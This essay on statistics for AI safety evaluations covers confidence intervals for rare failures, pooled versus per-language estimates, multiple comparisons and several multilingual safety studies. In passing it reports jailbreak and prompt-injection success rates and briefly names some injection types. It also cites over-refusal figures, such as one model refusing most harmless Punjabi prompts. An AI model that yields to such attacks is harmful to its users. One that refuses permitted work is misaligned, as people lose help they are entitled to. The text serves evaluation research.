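The normal-approximation confidence interval doesn't work for small cells and rare failures. If 1 of 12 responses is unsafe, the 95% interval runs from −7% to 24%, which includes impossible negative rates. If none of the 12 is unsafe, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 0%, so a cell with almost no data appears to have a perfectly known failure rate.

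In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the approximation in large samples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with each model's true accuracy drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell well short of 95%. If a cell has no failures, every resample has no failures either.

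The shortfall can be much larger than 2.5 points in safety tests, because their failure rates are close to zero. With a true failure rate of 3% and 100 prompts, the normal-approximation interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. Nearly all of the misses happen when the test finds no failures or just one, which puts the whole interval below the true rate and makes the model look safer than it is.

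In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations with true rates as low as 2%. Confidence intervals from the normal approximation averaged 69% coverage with 15 items and 91% with 100. In the worst setting, coverage was 17%.

Two older methods avoid the problem. The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but doesn't calculate the standard error from the observed rate. Instead, it includes every true rate p that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/n), of the observed rate. A true rate of 10% has a sizeable standard error even if the test happened to find no failures, so the interval can't shrink to nothing. Solving for p gives an interval centered on

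(observed rate + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. This center is always closer to 50% than the observed rate is.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities without approximation. Its upper limit is the true failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would have that probability.

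| Failures | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 24% | 0% to 26% |
| 1 of 12 | −7% to 24% | 1.5% to 35% | 0.2% to 38% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3 of 100 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. In Arawjo's simulations, it averaged 97.6% coverage and was about 10% wider than the Wilson interval, which averaged 95.3% coverage and had at least 90.8% in every setting. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. That assumption is far from the truth for failure rates of a few percent, and they found that this kind of mismatch makes the Bayesian interval too wide in small samples.

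A cell of 12 prompts is too small to be informative under any method. Arawjo's software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items, so it would exclude every cell in the grid of seven languages and 16 policy areas.

### What zero failures can show

Many small cells will have no failures at all, and for these there is a simple shortcut. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

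(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the solution is about

p = 3/n

This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after zero failures in n prompts. The exact limits in the table are slightly higher, at about 3.7/n, because they are two-sided, with 2.5% for error in each direction.

By the rule of three, 12 clean responses show only that the failure rate is probably below 25% (the exact calculation gives 22%). Claiming that a model fails less than 1% of the time in Korean requires about 300 Korean prompts without a failure, and claiming less than 0.1% requires about 3,000. If the pooled rate is 3%, it takes about 99 prompts without a failure to show that a subgroup is safer than average.

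The interval around a pooled rate is much narrower than the one around a subgroup's own rate, but it covers only uncertainty about the overall rate, not the gap between that rate and the subgroup's. With 42 failures in 1,400 prompts, the pooled Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 4.0%. If a subgroup's true rate were 5%, a pooled interval like this would usually exclude it, and collecting more prompts in other languages would only make the interval narrower.

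Lin and colleagues propose showing this dependence by calculating intervals for a range of assumed limits on the bias and reporting the b-value, the limit at which a significant result stops being significant. Evaluators could do something similar with a pooled failure rate. For example, they might want to claim that the model fails on fewer than 5% of Korean prompts about weapons. The pooled interval ends at 4.0%, so the claim holds only if that cell's true rate is no more than about one point above the overall rate. The cell's twelve responses can't establish that, even though none were failures, because their Wilson interval reaches 24%.

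## Why the lowest average error can be the wrong goal for safety

The estimate with the lowest mean squared error may still not tell people what they need to know. Someone who opens a safety report could want any of these numbers:

- the overall failure rate for a given mix of users
- the failure rate in each subgroup
- the failure rate in the worst subgroup
- a measure of how much the subgroups differ, such as the between-group variance

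A model might give unsafe answers to 1% of prompts in each of six languages and to 15% in a seventh. With equally many prompts in each language, the expected pooled rate is 3%. That is the right overall rate for a developer who expects people to use all seven languages equally, but it doesn't match the rate in any single language, and the rate in the seventh is five times as high. A model that failed on 3% of prompts in every language would have the same expected pooled rate.

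### The pooled rate depends on the mix

The overall failure rate is each language's rate multiplied by its share of use, added up over the languages. For the same model, it could be almost anything between 1% and 15%:

| Share of use in the 15% language | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 14.3% (equal use of all seven) | 3.0% |
| 30% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 8.0% |

A pooled rate therefore means little unless the evaluators state the weights they used. Readers can't recover the seven languages' rates from the pooled rate, but if the evaluators publish those rates too, readers can calculate the overall rate for their own users.

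Changing the weights can also change which of two models looks better. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) uses BenchHub, a taxonomy of test questions, to compare open-weight models by category. In 29.5% of pairs, the model that did better in science did worse in art and sports. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measures how evenly models perform across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. Where performance was uneven, the overall score was more likely to overstate a model's broad competence, so the paper recommends reporting a measure of evenness alongside the overall score. Both papers study ability, but the same arithmetic applies to safety scores.

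### Seven languages with eight prompts each

Suppose evaluators test the model above with eight prompts in each language, or 56 in all. The table gives the mean squared errors in squared percentage points.

| | Direct estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each 1% language | 12 | 9 |
| The 15% language | 159 | 149 |
| Total over seven languages | 234 | 201 |

With eight prompts per language, the pooled estimate has a lower total mean squared error than the direct estimates (0.020 against 0.023, with the rates written as fractions), and a lower error even for the language that fails 15% of the time. Choosing the estimate by mean squared error would therefore mean publishing 3% for every language, including that one. The direct estimates have the lower total error from about 9.5 prompts per language.

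Pooling would be a bad way to find the unsafe language. The pooled estimate is below 10% in more than 99% of such tests, and it doesn't show which language has the failures. A table with separate results for each language would show at least one failure in the language with the 15% failure rate 73% of the time, and one failure in eight is a rate of 12.5%.

For this language, both estimates are typically off by about 12 points, but the pooled one is almost always too low. Squared error treats a 12-point underestimate and a 12-point overestimate as equally bad, which is hard to defend if the underestimate leaves people with an unsafe product.

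The separate table can also miss the problem. In the other 27% of tests, no failures appear in the unsafe language, and its direct estimate of 0% is further from the truth than the pooled 3%. But the Wilson interval for no failures in eight prompts runs from 0% to 32%, so a table with intervals would at least show that the test hadn't ruled out a serious problem.

### Missed harms and false alarms

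The main argument for reporting results separately is that missing a problem can do more harm than a false alarm. If a developer doesn't notice that a model is unsafe in one language, speakers of that language may get harmful answers for months. A false alarm may take a few dozen extra prompts and some of a reviewer's time to check.

Suppose the developer looks more closely at any language with enough failures in the small test:

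| Failures needed to trigger a check | Chance of checking the 15% language | Chance of checking at least one 1% language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 73% | 38% |
| 2 of 8 | 34% | 2% |

Checking after a single failure is the better policy here if missing the unsafe language is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a needless check. This assumes that one of the languages is unsafe. If only one test in ten included an unsafe language, and the model failed 1% of the time in every language in the other nine tests, the threshold would rise to about 13. For serious harms, even that ratio seems easy to exceed. A developer who has only the pooled rate can't choose between these policies and has to check every language or none.

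When a clinical trial involves many statistical tests, researchers normally demand stronger evidence from each one to limit false positives. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), guidance from the European Union's medicines agency, calls this adjustment "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when the tests serve only to flag possible risks of a drug. It adds that a substantial difference in side effects will raise concern whatever its p-value.

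Pooling also tends to make its largest errors on the most unusual group. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) predicted 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of a season from their first 45 at-bats. They moved each player's average about 79% of the way toward the group average. Compared with using the players' own averages, this cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

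One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an exceptional hitter. He began the season at .400 and batted .346 for the rest of it. The formula predicted .290, which was off by .056, while his own early average was off by .054. The harm was small in this case, but Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for one member of a group of k can reach about k/4 times that of the direct estimate. For 18 players, it can reach 4.6 times.

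Limiting how far the formula may move any player's average could reduce that worst case to about 1.5 times while keeping 80% of the savings. So protecting the unusual case need not reduce overall accuracy much. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2026) traces the "Clemente problem" to the combination of squared error with the assumption that exceptional cases are extremely rare. It proposes penalizing huge errors more heavily, or equivalently assuming that exceptions are more common.

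Some researchers go further and judge a model only by its worst subgroup. Like the minimax regret criterion, this protects people whose outcomes would be outweighed in an average. In a small test, however, the worst observed rate is a poor estimate of the worst true rate.

### The worst of many noisy cells

In the 1990s and 2000s, American charities spent heavily on small schools, partly because small schools were so common among the best performers. In Pennsylvania, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as one would expect. But small schools were also unusually common among the 50 lowest-scoring schools, according to Machine Design's *Bad math for fixing bad math scores*. A school with few pupils has a noisier average, so it is more likely to land at either end of a ranking. Wainer, in *The Most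 Dangerous Equation*, lists this among the costly mistakes people have made by ignoring how sample size affects variation, and puts the spending at more than a billion dollars.

Safety results by cell have the same problem. In the earlier grid of 112 cells, with 12 prompts and a true failure rate of 5% in each, the highest observed failure rate will be about 26% on average. A rule against releasing a model if any cell exceeds 10% would block this model almost every time, although no cell is actually worse than any other. With seven languages, 200 prompts in each and the same true rate, the highest observed rate would be about 7% on average.

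Evaluators exaggerate differences between groups for the same reason. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common measures of unequal performance overstate the true differences between groups when samples are finite. These measures include the gap between the best and worst groups, the largest deviation from the average, and the variance between groups. In a simulation with 5,000 people, the overstatement grew as Lum and colleagues divided the same people into more groups, and it occurred even when the model performed equally well for every group. An evaluator who finds a larger gap across 40 languages than across 15 age groups may therefore wrongly conclude that language matters more.

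Subtracting the sampling variance, as in the earlier test of seven languages, corrects the estimated between-group variance but not its bootstrap intervals, because the observed results already contain noise and resampling them adds more. In a simulation with 100 equally accurate groups of 50 people, the usual 95% intervals never included the true between-group variance of zero. Subtracting both rounds of noise raised the coverage to 99.7%.

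Lum and colleagues then trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Based on the uncorrected intervals, the share of high earners the model correctly identified appeared to differ by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data couldn't rule out equal performance. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data.

False alarms like these can also do harm. A developer who spends a month trying to fix a weakness in Korean that doesn't exist has a month less to fix a real one in Hindi. Lum and colleagues warn that retraining a model to remove a difference that isn't there will probably make it less useful for every group.

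The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of comparisons. EMEA gives the example of five subgroup tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, which together have a 12% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. In the 112-cell grid, a one-sided test at the 5% level would flag a cell with three failures in 12 prompts, and with the correction it would take five. The effect on a cell with a true failure rate of 30% is severe:

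| Test | False alarms expected if every cell is at 5% | Chance of flagging a cell at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level in each cell | 2.2 | 75% |
| With Bonferroni correction | 0.02 | 28% |

Medical statisticians disagree on how to balance false alarms against missed harms. According to *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, the international guideline ICH E9 considers adjusting for multiple comparisons useful even when missing a harm matters more, which is hard to reconcile with EMEA's advice. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* notes that a single trial can produce several hundred kinds of unplanned adverse events, and that corrections like Bonferroni's make researchers more likely to miss real ones. It recommends treating analyses of these events as exploratory.

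Much of the disagreement goes away if evaluators distinguish warnings from claims of safety. EMEA's exemption covers tests that flag risks. Under the same guidance, a company that wants to claim its drug is safer in some respect must meet the standard for claims of effectiveness. By the same logic, a developer could investigate every suspicious cell without correction, but would need a correction before claiming that the model is unusually safe in the best-scoring of ten languages.

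A warning still shouldn't include the exaggerated number. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) develops a correction for effects estimated in a subgroup that researchers picked for its striking result. The correction removes most of the exaggeration, but the remainder can be about as large as the standard error, which is about 6 percentage points in the 112-cell grid.

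Evaluators of AI models can do better by writing new prompts for the flagged cells, because the new results aren't affected by the luck that got those cells flagged. If the first round flags two or three of the 112 cells, testing each with 100 new prompts takes 200 to 300 prompts. Bringing all 112 cells up to 100 would take almost 10,000. False alarms therefore take fairly little extra testing, provided the developer retests before repairing anything. Retesting only the flagged cells won't find unsafe cells that the first round missed.

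### When the mix of prompts creates or hides a gap

More prompts reduce noise, but both pooled and separate results can mislead even without any. Suppose a developer tests an old model mostly in English and its successor equally in English and Hindi:

| | English | Hindi | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| New model | 5 of 500 (1%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) |

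The new model is safer in both languages, but its pooled failure rate is almost twice as high because half of its prompts are in the harder language. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) illustrates it with made-up data about a drug that looks beneficial overall but is harmful in every age group. A developer could also make a worse model look better by testing it on a larger share of English prompts.

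Using the same language weights for both models solves the problem. With equal weights for English and Hindi, the old model fails 7% of the time and the new one 5.5%. With 90% English, the rates are 3% and 1.9%. A model that is safer in every language is safer under any shared set of weights, so it can't look worse overall if both models get the same prompts. It can look worse when readers compare reports from two developers, or when a developer adds languages to a test between releases.

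Even with the same prompts, pooling can hide changes that go in opposite directions or occur only in some circumstances. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The combined results showed no such effect, but separating the questions by context showed that fairness had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

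Separate rates have the opposite problem, because a gap between groups doesn't prove that the model treats them differently, though readers tend to take it as proof. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor of a yes-or-no outcome generally performs differently across groups when the groups themselves differ. For example, if the available information puts everyone in one group at a 10% risk of a disease and everyone in another at 40%, the best yes-or-no guess is "no" for everybody, which will be wrong for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second.

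This argument carries over only partly to safety tests. A prompt usually has a safe answer in any language, so nobody has to accept a higher failure rate in Hindi as unavoidable. But a different mix of prompts can still produce a gap between languages. Suppose a model fails on 10% of self-harm prompts and 1% of all others, in English and Hindi alike. If self-harm makes up 20% of the English prompts and 60% of the Hindi ones, the overall failure rates are 2.8% in English and 6.4% in Hindi.

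To separate the two explanations, Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation." The evaluator reweights the results from the whole test to match one group's mix of prompts, then subtracts this figure from the group's own rate. Here, reweighting to 60% self-harm prompts gives 6.4%, the same as the Hindi rate, so the mix of topics explains the whole gap. If evaluators happened to write more self-harm prompts in Hindi, the gap is an artifact of the test. If Hindi speakers do ask about self-harm more often, they face a higher risk, and the developer should improve how the model handles self-harm prompts rather than its Hindi.

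Similar overall rates can be just as misleading. If the model failed on 20% of Hindi self-harm prompts but only 10% of the Hindi test covered self-harm, its overall failure rate in Hindi would be 2.9%. That is nearly the same as in English, although the model is twice as likely to fail on a self-harm prompt in Hindi as on one in English.

Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to test their method on two tasks, predicting who earned more than $50,000 and predicting who had public health insurance. Differences in people's recorded characteristics accounted for much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups on the income task, but generally not on the insurance task. The same kind of gap can therefore have different causes in different tasks. Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing controlled results alongside the ordinary ones.

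A controlled evaluation can't show that a model is good. If a model failed on half of all self-harm prompts in every language, controlling for topic would remove the gap between languages, but the model would still fail just as often. Controlling for topic also can't correct for biased selection. Suppose evaluators collect conversations that users have reported as harmful, and Hindi speakers report fewer because the reporting form is in English. A conversation's chance of entering the test then depends on both its outcome and its language, and reweighting by topic can't recover the true rates unless the evaluators know how often each group reports harmful conversations.

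Pfohl and colleagues stress that these problems remain however large the dataset is, and they leave the additional errors from small samples to future work. Those errors make the problems harder to diagnose in a small test. To find out whether topic explains a gap between languages, evaluators need to compare results for the same topic in each language, but each combination of topic and language has only a dozen prompts.

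## How much safety results differ by language, domain and people

Larger studies can help evaluators judge whether groups are similar enough to pool. Several appeared in 2026, and some published enough numbers to estimate the true spread between groups. Most of these studies compare languages. Harm domains get less attention, and groups of people get very little.

### Languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English, including 125 harmless ones. Most of the prompts were about sensitive matters such as caste, religion, politics and health. Native speakers translated the set into each language, which gave 6,000 prompts per model. GPT-4o then labeled every response as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

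For each model, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give the standard deviation of the "safe" rate across languages. (Their results table calls it variance, but they define it as a standard deviation.) Squaring it and subtracting the sampling variance for 500 prompts gives an estimate of the between-group variance, S². The break-even sample size is p(1 − p)/S², where p is the model's average "safe" rate.

| Model | Average "safe" rate | Observed spread (points) | Spread without noise (points) | Break-even prompts per language |
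|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 7.0 | 6.8 | 30 |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 11.7 | 11.6 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 6.0 | 5.6 | 77 |
| Cohere Command A | 59.2% | 14.0 | 13.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 5.5 | 5.1 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 | 56.9% | 11.7 | 11.5 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.4% | 12.2 | 12.0 | 17 |
| Cohere Command R | 33.8% | 13.0 | 12.8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 11.0 | 10.9 | 9 |
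| Qwen 1.5 | 4.6% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 28 |

With 500 prompts per language, separate rates are clearly better for all ten models. Pooling would multiply the total squared error by about 5 for GPT-4o mini and by almost 50 for Mistral 7B. For four of the models, 14 prompts per language would be enough for separate rates to have less error than pooling.

But a response can miss the "safe" label by being harmful, vague or a refusal, and only harmful responses are failures in the sense used so far. Grok-3's "safe" rate varies by 7 points between languages, but only 0.98% of its responses were unsafe, or about 59 out of 6,000. Even if all 59 had come from one language, the standard deviation of the unsafe rate would be 3.4 points. If the standard deviation were instead half the average unsafe rate, the break-even sample size would be about 400 prompts rather than 30.

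The length limit may also have added to the spread. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cut responses off at 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and some scripts need more tokens per word than others. In one of their published examples, the judge labeled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete. Ambiguous labels were especially common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

They found that all the translations of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Agreement can be this low even when each language usually gets the same label as the others. If each of 12 languages independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree about 12% of the time. Some of the differences are large, though. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, about twice its rate in Bengali, the next highest. With 125 harmless prompts per language,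 noise can't explain a gap of 31 points.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that some developers' models are least safe in languages with little training data, as researchers usually expect, but other developers' models are not. They tested 16 models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They ran each model at up to four settings for how random the output is, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which produced 1.9 million responses in total. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations.

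The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found that the models had failed to understand the other languages in only about 2% of cases, and removing those cases changed each rate by less than one percentage point.

These four rates have a variance of 17.3 squared percentage points, some of which is noise. Each language has about 50,000 responses to the same 315 prompts. Noise would contribute only 0.03 to the variance if all the responses were independent, and 4.3 if every response to a given prompt came out the same way. The true spread is therefore between 3.6 and 4.2 percentage points, and the break-even sample size is between about 80 and 100 prompts per language. The break-even size is probably higher across all ten languages, because these four include both the most and the least safe.

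Most of this spread comes from English. The variance of the other three rates is 2.6, less than the 3.9 that noise could produce if each language had its own 315 prompts and answers to the same prompt never varied. An evaluator could reasonably pool Javanese, Swahili and Bengali for these models but should keep English separate. Pooling all four gives 16.1%, which makes the models look safer than they are for English speakers, whose results readers tend to treat as the baseline.

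The pattern changes with the test. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Those 22 included eight more OpenAI configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than on MultiJail. In a safety report on GPT-5.2 and six other models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. Under one jailbreak, a technique for talking a model out of its safeguards, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. A handful of prompts in each language would expose a gap that large, but nobody could have predicted it from the MultiJail results, in which Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the models that did worst in English.

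The same report includes "multilingual safety" scores in up to 18 languages, such as 77.5% for GPT-5.2. These scores measure how well a model recognizes unsafe text when it acts as a judge, not how often its own answers are unsafe, but they are still useful for comparing spreads. They are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how much of the unsafe text the model catches with how often it is right when it flags text as unsafe. On prompts from a standard dataset, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in all 17 languages. On prompts that Ma and colleagues built from each country's own AI rules, it scored between 0.74 in Japanese and 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese. The second dataset may reveal weaknesses that translated prompts miss, but its questions differ between languages, so part of the spread could come from differences in difficulty.

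The joint testing exercise by national AI safety institutes found moderate gaps between languages. Vij and colleagues report that on average 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and that every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. The two models didn't have the same weak languages, and in Kiswahili their results differed by up to 31 points within a single harm category. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later exercise that applied a similar method to AI agents in English and eight other languages. The testers also translated the instructions that accompany each task, to see whether the language of the instructions affects the outcome. If it does, "Korean" could mean a Korean request under English instructions or a conversation entirely in Korean, and the two might need separate rates.

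Evidence like this has persuaded at least part of the industry that a single overall score is not enough. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, harm category, method of attack and disagreement between raters. It sets no minimum sample size. Combining ten languages, five harm categories and three methods of attack would alone produce 150 subgroups.

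The brief also says that a language gap can arise either in the model or in the filters a company puts around it, and recommends testing the two separately. A model might behave the same in all languages while its filter works only in English, so the variation across languages measured on one gives only limited support for pooling languages when reporting results for the other.

### Harm domains

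Vij and colleagues tested every harm category in several languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest overall, and those against intellectual property violations were among the strongest. The size of the gap between languages, and even its direction, depended on the harm category.

Pooling results across tasks can hide differences between languages. Averaged over all tasks, the models did about one point worse or better in French than in English. But they did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection, in which the user slips in instructions that override the model's original ones. Results also varied by type of prompt injection. In French, both models handled more than 90% of attacks that disguise forbidden words but only about 20% of those that manipulate the format of the output.

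The differences were larger in Japanese. Human reviewers judged 81 of one model's 400 responses (20.3%) unacceptable on prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Prompt injections against the same model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. Combining the 400 ordinary prompts with the 251 injection prompts gives a Japanese failure rate of about 37%, far from either separate rate. Six prompts of each kind would be enough for the separate rates to be more accurate than the combined one.

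The other model's corresponding rates in Japanese were 7.5% on ordinary prompts and 33% on injections. Injections succeeded 23% of the time in English, so the gap between languages was 10 points, compared with 37 for the first model. Both models were weaker in Japanese, but an evaluator who used the first model's gap to plan a test of the second would have expected a gap almost four times as large as the one measured.

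Zhang and colleagues break down the rate of unsafe answers by 18 harm categories, averaged over all their models and languages. The rate ranged from 2.2% for requests for someone's personal information to 13.5% for child abuse. The average across categories was 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Taken at face value, these figures imply a break-even sample size of about 92 prompts per category for a single model.

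The real figure could be much higher, because noise may account for most of the spread. With 315 prompts and 18 categories, each category has about 17 or 18 prompts, or somewhat more where prompts carry several labels. Some prompts are far more likely than others to get an unsafe answer from any model, so a category's rate depends heavily on which prompts it contains. If the failure rates of individual prompts had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, chance alone would produce the 3.0-point spread between categories, even if the categories were equally dangerous. The 1.9 million responses measure the behavior of these 315 prompts very precisely, but they don't reduce this noise because they add no new prompts.

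The safety ranking of most categories varied from one model to the next. Requests for personal information seem to be an exception, since they ranked as the safest category in at least half of the configurations.

The study also found that safety is mainly "unidimensional", meaning that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request tends to refuse the others too. This supports ranking models by a single score. It doesn't justify pooling results across kinds of request, because every model could still fail more often on requests about weapons than on requests about fraud.

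Ma and colleagues tested newer models on five English or Chinese benchmarks that cover different risks. GPT-5.2's failure rates were:

| Benchmark | Main subject | Prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 100 | 2.0% |
| StrongREJECT | Forbidden instructions | 331 | 3.3% |
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe requests of many kinds | 440 | 7.7% |
| ALERT | Broad range of safety risks | 100 | 8.0% |
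| Flames | Human values, in Chinese | 100 | 21.0% |

The observed standard deviation is 7.5 points, or 7.1 after subtracting noise, so the break-even sample size is about 14 prompts per benchmark. Leaving out Flames cuts the spread to about 2.5 points and raises the break-even size to roughly 80. One unusual group can therefore make separate reporting look worthwhile for every group, when it might be enough to report that group separately and pool the rest.

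Flames could be unusual because of its language, subject or difficulty. It is the only Chinese benchmark of the five, and its prompts are deliberately adversarial. Ma and colleagues also removed prompts that a weaker model handled easily from Flames, ALERT and BBQ before drawing their 100.

Other models were weak on different benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL matched GPT-5.2 on StrongREJECT but failed 55% of the time on BBQ. ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 had the best result on ALERT but failed a quarter of the time on StrongREJECT. A developer can't safely assume that its own model performs similarly across domains because another developer's model did.

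These results suggest that the largest differences are often in particular combinations of language and topic. That would favor reporting each combination separately, though even this may not be fine enough. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder or easier each prompt was in each language than its English difficulty and the language's general effect would predict. Language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in these gaps. The rest was specific to individual prompts, sometimes because of a bad translation. A table of languages by harm categories would miss much of this variation, even with many prompts in each cell.

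### People

None of the studies so far compares different kinds of user. Their prompts don't describe the user, so the results can't show whether a model is less safe with teenagers than with adults, or with women than with men. Language is a weak substitute for a description, because a prompt in Urdu suggests something about where the user comes from but nothing about the user's age.

*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) comes closest to varying the person. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues gave three language models a prompt with a description such as "female, urban locale, age 18–25, college education, Asian ethnicity" and asked for a safety score between 0 and 1. GPT-4o's scores depended least on the description.

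This measures something narrower than the paper's title suggests. The models only rated prompts and never answered them, so the scores don't show how often a person like this would get a harmful answer. It is also unclear whether the person described is meant to be rating the prompt or asking it. The descriptions come from DICES, an earlier dataset, where they describe the people who rated conversations. But when Naseem and colleagues generated extra prompts, they asked for ones that reflected such a person's worldview, as though the person were asking the question.

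There is more evidence on how results differ with the people a prompt mentions, because tests for stereotypes depend on who those people are. Many BBQ questions ask about two people from different social groups without giving enough information to answer. In one, a teenager and an "old geezer" are interviewed about keeping up with technology, and the question is who is out of touch. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but Qwen3-VL chose the older person. On the 100 BBQ questions that Ma and colleagues used, accuracy ranged from 45% for Qwen3-VL to 99% for Gemini 3 Pro.

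Those results show that models differ, but not which groups they treat worst. BBQ covers 11 kinds of bias, such as age, religion and disability, so a sample of 100 questions has about nine for each. At Qwen3-VL's overall rate, a result from nine questions has a standard error of almost 17 percentage points. The full benchmark has about 58,000 questions, so more were available, but the resources needed to run and check them limited the sample.

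In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized an exercise in which people tried to draw biased answers out of models in Asian languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. The Frontier Model Forum reports that over 350 participants from nine countries found more than 1,000 stereotypes. This is good evidence that the problem exists, and such an exercise can reveal prejudices that a test written in English would not cover. But a count of successful attempts isn't a failure rate. If participants found more stereotypes about women than about an ethnic minority, they may just have tried more often to elicit them.

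A fair comparison would change only the group mentioned in the prompt. In an example from Vij and colleagues, the judge model gave different verdicts on two versions of a story about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. One version was in English and had a hero called Caleb, while the other was in Farsi and had a hero with an Afghan name, so the verdicts could differ because of the name, the language or an error by the judge.

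Researchers have studied differences between human judges for longer. In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset that includes its raters' gender, race, age and education. Naseem and colleagues cite it as evidence that judgments of harm differ measurably by gender and age, but they also criticize it for drawing on too narrow a group of people. A difference between men and women in such a sample might not hold in another country.

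Two groups of judges with identical views would still produce somewhat different failure rates, because individual ratings vary. In the joint testing exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. As with languages, researchers have to subtract this noise before attributing the remaining difference to age or gender. Estimating the noise requires several judges in each group and some repeated ratings.

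In the same exercise, each language had its own reviewers, so differences between reviewers could look like differences between languages. English and French reviewers saw similar answers about how someone might disable copyright protections, but only the English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to be useful to a criminal. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of such mismatches to real differences in what the models wrote, so up to a fifth may have come from the reviewers.

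What counts as harmful sometimes depends on the reviewer's circumstances. The Cantonese reviewer applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired, so a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything. A reviewer under a different legal system could reach a different verdict without either being wrong.

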